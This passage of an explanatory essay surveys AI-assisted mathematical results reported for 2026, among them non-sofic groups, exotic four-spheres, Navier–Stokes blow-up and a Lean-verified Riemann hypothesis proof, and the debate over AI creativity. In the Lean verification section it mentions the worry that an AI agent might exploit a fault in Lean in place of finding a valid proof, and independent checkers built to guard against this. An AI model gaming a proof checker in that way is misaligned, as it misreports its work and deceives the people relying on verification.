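The conjecture is about flat space, but the pairs form a curved four-dimensional space. Tao therefore keeps only the pairs whose product has 1 as the coefficient of s²t, that is, those with ad + bc = 1. These pairs satisfy two equations in five unknowns, so they form a three-dimensional set. This set is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, because polynomial formulas convert between its points and three free coordinates. Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this equivalence.

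Alpöge's three points now make sense. The output (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for the cubic

s²t − ¼t³ = t (s − ½t)(s + ½t),

and the three inputs correspond to the three choices of the linear factor.

The counterexample needed no new definition, and the mathematics it uses is in textbooks. The geometric account shows that there was a short way to find the map, though the model may have found it differently. Schneier and Rafi suppose that the model combined an intuition from training with extensive computation.

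People developed the general method. Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) extends an explanation by David Speyer, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. It gives counterexamples in every dimension above two, including maps that send as many points as one likes to a typical output. Arno van den Essen, who wrote a book on the conjecture in 2000, has since published *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

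### Non-sofic groups

Rearrangements of a finite set, called permutations, are the most concrete kind of group. A group is sofic if permutations can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table with as little error as one likes. More exactly, for every finite collection of elements and every ε > 0, there must be a finite set and a permutation of it for each element such that:

- carrying out the permutation for h and then the one for g agrees with the permutation for gh, except on at most a fraction ε of the points;
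- the permutation for any element other than the identity moves all but at most a fraction ε of the points.

The integers under addition are sofic. Each integer k can act on N points arranged in a circle by moving every point k places round. There is no error if N is larger than the absolute values of the integers in question.

Mikhail Gromov introduced sofic groups in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss named them a year later. They became important because they satisfy several conjectures that nobody has proved for all groups. Tasmin Chu (2026), in *Mathematicians need to act*, writes that for 15 years mathematicians widely believed that non-sofic groups exist, but that it is hard to show that any given group is non-sofic. Such a proof must rule out every possible approximation.

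On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had obtained this result. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens for it and nine other results would have cost about $2,000 in total. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a Lean proof for each result. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the Lean proofs leave no step unproven.

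*A torsion-free non-sofic group* (Fournier-Facio, 2026) restates the criterion on which the proof depends. Let G be an infinite group with an infinite subgroup Γ, both with property (T), a strong form of rigidity. Γ and elements t₁, …, t_m must together generate G, and conjugation by each of these elements, which replaces g by tgt⁻¹, must carry Γ into itself. G must also contain a finitely generated subgroup J that commutes with Γ and shares only the identity with it, and conjugation by t₁ must carry J into Γ. Under these conditions, if G is sofic, then J is LEF, which means that finite groups can reproduce any finite part of J's multiplication table exactly.

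The rough argument starts by supposing that permutations of a finite set approximate G. Gábor Kun proved in 2016 that the set then breaks, after negligible changes, into pieces that Γ connects tightly, with no bottlenecks. Each extra element carries pieces into pieces, and since a permutation cannot send two points to the same place, almost every piece fills the one it is carried into. Conjugation by t₁ carries J into Γ, and Γ stays within its pieces, so J does too.

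J also commutes with Γ, so it acts on each piece by near-symmetries. Two near-symmetries of a piece this tightly connected agree either almost everywhere or almost nowhere. The near-symmetries therefore fall into finitely many classes that multiply exactly, and these classes form the finite group given by the criterion.

A non-sofic G requires a J that is not LEF. The model chose Thompson's group V, which rearranges infinite binary strings by exchanging their opening digits. V is infinite but is defined by a finite list of rules. It is also simple, so a map from V to another group that respects multiplication either sends distinct elements to distinct elements or sends every element to the identity. If a finite group reproduced a large enough part of V's multiplication table, it would satisfy the same rules, and there would be such a map from V to it. That map could not send every element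 to the identity, so the finite group would contain a copy of V, which is impossible because V is infinite.

The last requirement is a suitable G around V, which is hard to find because groups resembling V almost never have property (T). The model used matrices with entries in the binary Leavitt algebra, which is built from the operations of adding and deleting the first digit of a binary string. Mikhail Ershov and Andrei Jaikin-Zapirain had already shown that such matrix groups have property (T). Jean-Camille Birget and Volodymyr Nekrashevych independently noticed the link between Leavitt algebras and Thompson's groups in 2004.

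The earlier work was therefore substantial. The Rényi Institute, where Kun works, says the proof relies crucially on his results and his joint work with Andreas Thom. Fournier-Facio cites the same papers to contradict OpenAI's claim that no progress had been made for a decade, which the company withdrew on 3 August.

Fournier-Facio nonetheless considers the criterion new, mostly because of its statement. He writes that experts who knew the paper by Kun and Thom could probably have proved the criterion but might not have thought of it. There are countless ways to strengthen the results of that paper, many of which give false statements and many others useless ones, and an AI system can try a lot of them. In terms of Gowers's hint length, the hint would be the statement of the criterion, which is short but hard to guess.

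There is good evidence that the criterion was the hard part. Fournier-Facio saw an early version of the proof on 31 July, and the next evening he posted a different non-sofic group that satisfies the criterion without any Leavitt algebra. He used only facts he already knew. Unlike the original, his group is torsion-free, meaning that no positive power of a non-identity element equals the identity.

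Within a week, Kun and Thom published a more robust construction based on the criterion and on a theorem by Vadim Alekseev and Thom. That theorem had been circulating for a month, so specialists were already strengthening the same method in July. By October, with the help of another OpenAI construction, Sandhu and Thom had found a non-sofic group among the hyperbolic groups, whose geometry resembles that of negatively curved space (*An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group*, 2026). *Non-sofic Tarski monsters* (2026) then used that result to produce infinitely many non-sofic groups whose proper subgroups are all sofic.

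OpenAI also published the model's accounts of how it found the ten proofs, but these are readable reconstructions, like the summary for the unit distance problem.

### Exotic four-dimensional spheres

The four-dimensional sphere consists of the points at distance 1 from the origin in five-dimensional space. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches their points. They have the same smooth structure if some such map and its inverse are both smooth, meaning infinitely differentiable.

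GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) gives the example of y = x³, which matches the number line with itself. The map is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero. This does not give the line a second smooth structure, because the map y = x is smooth in both directions. To prove that a space is exotic, one must show that no map between it and the standard space is smooth in both directions.

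The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is the claim that every smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) lists the related questions about topology alone, which Stephen Smale settled for dimensions five and up in 1961, Michael Freedman for dimension four in 1982, and Grigori Perelman for dimension three in 2002–2003.

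In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. In *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, published on the Chinese site DoNews, 杨 (2026) reports that the papers run to about 465 pages and describes two separate ways to tell the new spheres from the standard one.

The first uses Khovanov homology, which assigns an algebraic object to every knot or link, and extends it to four dimensions with "lasagna fillings". To make a filling, one removes some balls from the four-dimensional space, draws a surface that meets the boundary of each ball in a link, and labels each ball with an element of that link's homology. These fillings, with equivalent ones identified, generate the lasagna module, which depends only on the space's smooth structure. For the standard sphere, the module over the rational numbers is one-dimensional. On the spaces in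 the paper, surfaces made of pairs of parallel tori with opposite orientations give several independent elements, so those spaces cannot be the standard sphere.

The second way uses gauge theory, a branch of geometry that grew out of particle physics. It counts the solutions, called nonabelian monopoles, of certain equations on a space that the model builds by gluing in thickened tori. The Lean proof follows this route and shows that at least one exotic sphere exists, while the papers go on to whole families of them. GeekRadar reports that a public build accepted the Lean proof with no gaps and only Lean's standard axioms.

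The first route draws heavily on earlier human work. According to *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026), it follows a programme that Kim Morrison helped develop and uses lasagna modules, which Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. Morrison has started a public project to write a Lean proof of this route too. Specialists began reading the papers only on 5 December, and nobody has yet traced the parts of the monopole route to earlier work. If the model introduced a method of its own, it is most likely in the monopole route, since separate papers deal with gluing and with counting monopoles.

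### The classification by Schneier and Rafi

On 25 August, after the first two of these results and before the third, Schneier and Rafi sorted AI advances in mathematics into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. In their article, republished on Schneier on Security, they call the Jacobian counterexample the most notable case of the first kind and place the unit distance disproof in the second. They compare the abilities involved with those behind Go programs and protein-folding systems. They consider developing a theory a larger task, in which mathematicians identify the objects central to a question and then come to understand them. They expect AI systems to do this one day, and guess it will be sooner rather than later.

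Henry Bradford, who agreed with them in his published letter, is a Cambridge mathematician whose field includes non-sofic groups (Plus Maths, *Henry Bradford*, 2026). He went through an early version of the non-sofic proof with Fournier-Facio the day before the announcement. His agreement therefore carries more weight than an outsider's. According to a comment that AInauten printed beneath the letter, proving that non-sofic groups exist would instead move AI towards original theory. But a new object is not a theory, and Fournier-Facio's account of the proof supports Bradford.

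The classification is logically flawed because its two categories overlap. "Counterexample" describes what a result does to a conjecture, while "known technique" describes how someone obtained it. The unit distance disproof belongs to both. The counterexample category also includes results of very different difficulty. Kevin Buzzard, in a post excerpted on skybrian, compares two AI counterexamples. The one to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck took about a thousand lines, and the one to a question of Erdős took about a million.

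Two weeks earlier, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) had examined the idea that language models are especially good at finding counterexamples. He agreed that their most famous results had mostly been counterexamples, but found the category hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, this means that there exists a number N beyond which every odd number is such a sum, yet nobody would call the theorem an example. Gowers also thinks that a counterexample should contradict something people had good reason to believe. Few if any experts strongly believed that all groups were sofic, so he calls the August result the first example of a non-sofic group, whereas OpenAI calls it a counterexample in its manuscript.

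Gowers's post also shows that constructing an object can require a new idea. A norm is a way of measuring length in n-dimensional space, and it corresponds to a symmetric convex body, its unit ball. The distance between two norms is the smallest C for which some linear image of one unit ball fits inside the other and covers it when enlarged C times. A theorem of Fritz John implies that this distance is at most n, but the standard examples were only about √n apart.

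In 1981 Efim Gluskin took a few random points on the sphere, added the standard basis vectors and the negatives of all these points, and used the smallest convex body containing them all as the unit ball. He proved that two such random bodies are very probably at least cn apart, for a fixed constant c. This is an existence result, but Gowers describes the idea behind it as "beautiful and highly influential".

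Of the three results here, the Jacobian counterexample fits the first category best, because almost nothing was left to prove once someone had written down the map. The non-sofic group fits neither category well. The link with Leavitt algebras is a transfer of known material, but the criterion is a new tool, much smaller than a theory, that several specialists immediately used.

The December disproof is a counterexample, but that label does not describe the two methods for telling the spheres apart. The lasagna route applies an existing programme for studying four-dimensional spaces to the most famous of them, so it does not use a technique in an unexpected place either. It is closer to the non-sofic proof, in which the model took a line of research further than its specialists had, and quite different from the unit distance disproof, which drew on a distant field.

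The claim that no AI system had built a theory holds up better than the classification. The Jacobian map needed no new theory, the non-sofic proof extended an existing one, and the lasagna route used a theory that people had built. The monopole route is the only part of the three results that could overturn the claim.

Gowers attributes the pattern to the same advantages he saw behind the unit distance disproof, wide knowledge and many attempts, and suspects people are still better at sensing which lines of attack are worth pursuing. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, the model often offered to reduce the problem to a narrower question. These reductions sounded promising at first, but less so after five of them had led to no progress. He expected models to be good at finding examples by trying standard objects or choosing objects at random. He thought people might have an advantage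 in leaving the object unspecified, working out what properties the proof needs, and only then looking for an object that has them.

The published non-sofic proof has this second form, since its criterion lists the properties that G and J must have before any particular group appears. A finished proof may not follow the order of discovery, but this example makes it harder to argue that models succeed only by trying familiar objects one after another.

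Gowers said he would be confident that models had overcome this limit if one produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap set problem. That proof vastly improved the old bounds with a method unlike anything he had considered, and it set off a flurry of further work. The non-sofic criterion also set off a flurry of work, but Fournier-Facio judged that experts could have proved it, which suggests that the method was less surprising. The lasagna route built on a human research programme, so it does not meet the test either.

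## Fluid equations and the Riemann hypothesis

The work on non-sofic groups and the lasagna route to exotic spheres both extended research that people had begun. The same question of credit arose on a larger scale in the autumn of 2026 with two of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians can say fairly exactly which ideas behind the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about flowing fluids, came from people. They are still working out what the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about prime numbers, contains.

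### Blow-up with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point and moment, and the left side is the fluid's acceleration. The right side contains the causes of that acceleration: differences in the pressure p, friction (ν is the viscosity), and any outside force f, such as gravity. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Without the friction term, these are the Euler equations. The Millennium problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with its speed becoming infinite somewhere after a finite time.

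Charles Fefferman's official statement of the problem, written in 2000, lets solvers use a smooth outside force. Most specialists left the force out because, according to Scientific American, they assumed it didn't affect whether a flow blows up.

When a force is allowed, the difficulty is to find a blow-up whose force stays smooth even at the moment of blow-up. One can write down almost any flow, including one that blows up, put it into the equation and solve for the force f that would produce it. But that force usually becomes infinite or jagged when the flow blows up, which the problem forbids.

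Two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, developed this approach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* contrasts it with the dominant method, which dates from 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a frictionless fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. By accounting for every possible error in the computation, they then proved that the fluid blows up.

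Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation, which Córdoba supervised, used no computers. The two mathematicians combine infinitely many layers, each a flow that does not blow up, into an "infinite cascade" that does blow up. By 2023 they had found a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations with an external force, but the force was not smooth.

For a simpler equation, which describes fluid seeping through porous ground, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a force that produces blow-up. The force was smooth in space at each moment, but they knew only that it stayed bounded over time. In 2026 Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu proved blow-up with a force that is smooth in space and time together, up to and including the moment of blow-up. Levent Alpöge is the Anthropic mathematician who announced the Jacobian counterexample, and Tristan Buckmaster is at New York University.

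On 7 September Alpöge and Buckmaster released blow-ups with smooth forces for several fluid equations, including the three-dimensional Euler equations. According to Forkast, they had worked on these for a year with Anthropic and OpenAI models. Twelve hours later OpenAI announced a blow-up with a smooth force for the Navier–Stokes equations. About 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, had found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging almost 5 million messages. Another model then wrote it in Lean in 17 hours. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates that the computing cost several million dollars.

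Fefferman calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. The claim that people already knew the connection is nearly true here, since they had decided to use the force and had invented the cascade. AI systems found how to keep the force smooth, which was the remaining obstacle and evidently a hard one.

It is unclear how independently OpenAI's model reached this route. The company acknowledges that it was inspired by rumours that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a Millennium problem. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from work the pair had done using OpenAI's models. Bubeck called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory". The agents may have chosen the forced route from the problem statement alone, a choice few specialists had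 made, or somebody may have given them the most valuable hint by pointing them towards it before they started.

### Blow-up without a force

Many specialists thought OpenAI had solved the wrong problem. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, describes the force as a loophole that the model found and exploited, although Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used it first. Córdoba defends it, arguing that all known fluids are under some external force. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, said that the Clay problem was settled but "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not". In mid-September three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without a force.

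The main problem stayed open for two more months. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports that on 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved, with heavy use of AI, that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved this for the Euler equations. Both proofs have Lean versions.

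The strategy for Navier–Stokes uses a scaling rule. If one shrinks a flow to half its size, doubles its speeds and runs it four times as fast, the result also obeys the equations. Suppose a flow turns into a half-size copy of itself after one second. The next copy appears after a quarter of a second, the next after a sixteenth, and infinitely many copies take only

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds,

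at which point the speed is infinite. The proof finds such a flow approximately by computer, then shows that an exact one exists nearby. Tao describes this as one of the expected paths to the result. It resembles Hou and Luo's approach more than the cascade.

| Date | Equations | Outside force | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2023 | a version of Euler | not smooth | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa |
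| 7 September 2026 | Euler | smooth | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI |
| 8 September 2026 | Navier–Stokes | smooth | OpenAI's agents |
| 20 November 2026 | Euler | none | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, with AI |
| 20 November 2026 | Navier–Stokes | none | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI |

### What Riemann conjectured

The Riemann zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

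which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum itself has no total. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and these zeros are called trivial. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others lie on one line, where the real part of s is 1/2.

The zeros matter because they control how the primes are spread. Let ψ(x) be the sum of Λ(n) over the whole numbers n up to x, where Λ is the von Mangoldt function that guided the random walk in Erdős problem #1196. ψ(x) stays close to x, and each zero with real part β contributes an oscillating error whose size grows like x^β. If the hypothesis is true, these errors grow only like √x. At x = 10²⁰, √x is 10¹⁰, whereas a zero with real part 0.9 would give an error on the scale of 10¹⁸. Most mathematicians believed the hypothesis, and Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that they had proved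 hundreds of theorems that assume it.

OpenAI's October release already included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that all the zeros have real parts below some fixed number less than 1. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one used hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof relied in part on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered.

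### Seventeen million lines of Lean

On 20 November Alpöge announced that, with Anthropic's Claude, he had proved the full hypothesis and the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions. These functions describe primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number, such as primes ending in 7. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

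A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had checked four things:

- The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and specialists had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the human project that produced it.
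- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison programs.
- The proof is valid, according to several checkers written in different programming languages.

The last check guards against a proof that exploits a fault in Lean. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such faults, and some people worried that an AI agent might use one instead of finding a valid proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an agent attempt this unless someone asked it to. He had recently written one of the checkers, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

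The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also ran the code through two checkers at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. So the proof is correct, but these checks don't show where its ideas came from.

### Who did what

Alpöge's note is the main evidence about that. He had hoped since his student days to work on the problem and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He says he began with a simplified setting where two quite different ideas could be combined, then guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He acknowledged having little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later steps.

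His timeline, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, runs from 6 October to 16 November. It starts with a determinant from OpenAI's October release, so one AI company's results helped lead to another's.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that, unlike other recent AI results, the proof seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge had worked with Claude repeatedly for months, according to a Quanta report summarized by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

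Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, which gives him a reason to praise it. But a mathematician who has solved the most famous problem in his subject also has a reason to keep the credit, and he gave much of it to Claude. The note is probably a fair outline, but it is too brief to show whether he or Claude proposed each idea.

### The route of the proof

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide linked to the Lean code, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate concerns sums over the primes similar to

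G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where n runs over the whole numbers up to y and γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of log 2π, which is 1.838. For y = 10, the sum over n is 9.114, so

G(10) = 9.114 − 23.026 + 15.772 = 1.860,

which is off by 0.022, well inside the allowed 0.146.

The proof establishes this band indirectly, by showing that certain positive combinations of such sums stay below an upper bound only slightly higher than √x throughout ranges of x that begin as far out as one likes. It needs no matching lower bound, because a zero to the right of the line would add a wave that grows too fast, and the wave's peaks would exceed the upper bound. The guide's version of this argument uses the Mellin transform, a standard tool that turns such a wave into an infinite value at a particular point.

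The last step uses Riemann's discovery that the nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the critical line, so if there are none to its right, there are none to its left.

Nearly all the difficulty is therefore in proving the ceiling. Alpöge describes his argument as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's proof of a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov bounds the number of points on a curve by using a function that has a repeated zero at each point. In the simplest case, a polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero m times at each of N points, then mN ≤ d, so N is at most d/m, and for a given d, more repeats give a better bound.

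Mathematicians test for repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers can't be differentiated in the usual sense. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeats with theta lifts, which convert one automorphic form (a highly symmetric function) into another with different symmetries. Each lift in a chain stands in for one repeat. Claude proposed that a sum over numbers up to X needs a chain of about √X lifts, which is a million for X = 10¹². Alpöge expected this line to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

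Specialists have so far had more success identifying the mathematics the proof uses than following its argument. Tao wrote that the proof appears to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and automorphic forms. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

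One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's sketch "reads like it was written by an insane person" and is worth taking seriously only because of the Lean code. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. On 1 December the Cambridge mathematician Jack Thorne lectured on the subject to hundreds of mathematicians in a packed theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

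The techniques so far seem to be known ones, but the chain of lifts could turn out to be more than a transfer. Mathematicians have long wanted a substitute for repeated zeros among the whole numbers, and one that also solved other problems would count as a new concept. That concept would be difficult to credit to Claude alone, because Alpöge says he and Claude arrived at the chain together.

There is little evidence about whether people would have found a proof on their own. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof without AI, which Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a few hours after Alpöge's. Masullo considers it far from ready, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

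### What people had predicted

In March Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require either mathematics of a new kind or a previously unknown link between two separate areas. In October he said on another podcast that the problem was still beyond AI, and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

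Other forecasters were also surprised. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with strong prediction records, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. In July, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one in about 2035. Gowers came closer, having bet in May that AI would soon solve problems that are hard to dismiss.

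Tao's October forecast about AI was wrong, but his March remark about the problem may prove half right. Nobody has found a new type of mathematics in the proof, but if no one had previously combined Stepanov's method with chains of theta lifts, the proof contains a new connection of the kind he described in March.

The expectation that the quasi-Riemann hypothesis needed new concepts had already proved wrong. When experts say that a problem needs a new concept, their main evidence is usually that known techniques have failed. But those techniques may have failed because nobody had combined them in the right way, and a person can try only a few combinations in a career.

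The forecasts also weaken the suspicion that AI systems had earlier solved only the famous problems that happened to be easy for them. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem, so it wasn't an example chosen afterwards. That doesn't make the problem typical, since Alpöge saw an opening in one particular October result.

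### Zador's map of five proofs

Mathematicians often say that AI proofs draw on more areas of mathematics than human ones. With Claude's help, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to make this visible in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, which compares five proofs formalized in Lean. AI systems found two of them, the Riemann proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. People found the other three: the proofs of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, Lennart Carleson's 1966 theorem on Fourier series, and Fermat's Last Theorem.

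Zador grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields by title and topic. A program then assigned each Lean file, along with every step in it, to a field based on the file's name and the names of the results inside.

He calculated two numbers for each proof. One is the effective number of fields, which is 1 if every step belongs to one field and N if the steps are spread evenly over N fields. Zador doesn't give his formula, but a common one divides 1 by the sum of the squared shares. A proof with half its steps in one field and a quarter in each of two others would then score

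1 ÷ (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 2.7.

The other number is the share of links between steps that connect different fields, where a link means that one step uses another. The Riemann proof ranked highest on both measures, with 12 fields and 29% of links crossing fields.

This is weak evidence that AI proofs are broader. Five proofs is a very small sample, and the Riemann hypothesis might need a broad proof whoever finds it. Only a human proof of the same theorem would show whether the breadth comes from the problem or the prover. Zador, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, also used a rougher method to assign steps for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes.

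The numbers also depend on how the code is written. A Lean proof has to include whatever Mathlib lacks, so a theorem in a well-covered area may look narrower than it is. File names are a crude guide to content, and here AI wrote the files. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Nobody knows whether the shorter proof would give the same numbers.

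Breadth is not the same as creativity. Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more deeply than a person could. Alpöge's account doesn't fit this comparison well. He says he and Claude followed an analogy with a known proof, tried it in a simple setting, and used it to decide what to look for, which greatly narrows a search.

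### Judging a proof that nobody yet understands

De Toffoli and Duede point out that readers normally don't have to trust anyone to accept a proof, because in principle they can check each step themselves. Reading Alpöge's code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days, so in practice everyone relies on the programs that checked it. Zador likens such a proof to a scientific theory that predicts correctly but is too big for anyone to grasp.

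People can't judge how creative a proof is until they understand it, though their understanding doesn't make it more creative. By Boden's definition, a creative product is new, surprising and valuable. The proof is new, and the failed forecasts show that it was surprising. Its value is harder to assess, because any proof would have equally benefited the hundreds of theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis. The value of this one depends on whether its methods work elsewhere, and people can't find out until they can use them.

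People are already making progress. Sernau's version would take under three days to read at the same speed, though reading it is not the same as understanding it. Its shorter length suggests that much of the original was repetition or detours. Tao listed the three November results by how far people had "digested" them, with the Euler proof first, the Navier–Stokes proof second and the Riemann proof last. He expects the process to take some time, but notes that there is at least a human author who can help. Alpöge expects the argument to be massively simplified and has promised to write it up properly.

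Alpöge's published sketch amounts to a hint, and the experts who read it could not make sense of it, let alone reconstruct the proof. By Gowers's measure of hint length, that for now places the proof well above the unit distance disproof, whose hints are fairly short. But the sketch may be a bad hint, since Alpöge wrote that he was partly paraphrasing an AI summary of steps he did not fully understand. Hint length will be a better measure here once someone who understands those steps can write the hints.

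### Do the criteria keep moving?

Less than a week after the announcement, a colleague told the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that no AI has ever come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis because AI is incapable of genuine creativity. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) replies that critics have never moved the goalposts so frantically. In September 2025 he had said he would bet on AI rather than a person to solve the problem.

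He also argues that, "almost by definition", AI can't meet the new standard. An open problem gains that kind of prestige over years as people try to solve it, but the best models have been doing research-level mathematics for less than a year.

One could answer that posing questions has always mattered. Riemann's conjecture shaped number theory for more than 160 years without a proof, and Erdős is famous partly for the problems he left to others. Some critics had also set a high standard before November. Schneier and Rafi were already asking for new conceptual frameworks in August, when they could have cited the non-sofic groups as a result that fell short. Critics who asked for this all along have not changed their standard, and the Riemann proof has not yet shown them wrong.

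Häggström's colleague, however, treated posing great questions as a requirement for any creativity. Andrew Wiles did not pose Fermat's Last Theorem, but his proof of it is still considered creative, so a machine's proof cannot be dismissed merely because somebody else asked the question. Asking for new questions is a reasonable test of a separate ability, though a fairer test would be whether mathematicians choose to work on questions that AI systems pose.

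## What human inventors of concepts drew on

People who say that machines cannot invent concepts usually rely on a belief about how human inventors worked. Some believe that people create from nothing. Others accept that people build on earlier ideas, but think they also draw on bodily experience or on a life shared with other mathematicians, both of which they say machines lack. Groups, Fuchsian functions, Einstein's equivalence principle and the Turing machine are good tests of these beliefs because their inventors were clearly creative.

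### Galois's groups

Since the sixteenth century, mathematicians had known how to solve equations of degree two, three and four with formulas that use only arithmetic and roots such as √ and ∛. In 1824 Niels Abel proved that no such formula solves every equation of degree five. Some of these equations, such as x⁵ = 2, can be solved with roots. Évariste Galois, who died in 1832 at the age of 20, found what distinguishes the solvable equations from the rest.

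Joseph-Louis Lagrange had laid the groundwork around 1770 by asking why the older formulas for solving equations worked. The four roots of a degree-four equation, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, can be ordered in 24 ways, but the expression r₁r₂ + r₃r₄ takes only three different values across all of them. Those three values solve an equation of degree three, from which one can recover the original roots. For degree five, Lagrange's approach leads to an equation of degree six, which does not help solve the original.

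Galois made the reorderings of an equation's roots the object of study. He kept only those that preserve every algebraic relation among the roots with rational coefficients. For example, the roots of (x² − 2)(x² − 3) = 0 are √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. Such a reordering can send √2 only to itself or to −√2, because the result must also square to 2. Likewise, it can send √3 only to itself or to −√3. This leaves 4 of the 24 reorderings, and they form a group.

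Galois proved that an equation can be solved with roots exactly when its group contains a chain of suitable smaller groups, each smaller than the last by a prime factor, ending in a group with one element. The group of x⁵ = 2 has 20 elements, and its chain has sizes 20, 10, 5 and 1. The group of x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 contains all 120 reorderings of its five solutions. Its chain stops at 60, so no formula with roots gives the solutions.

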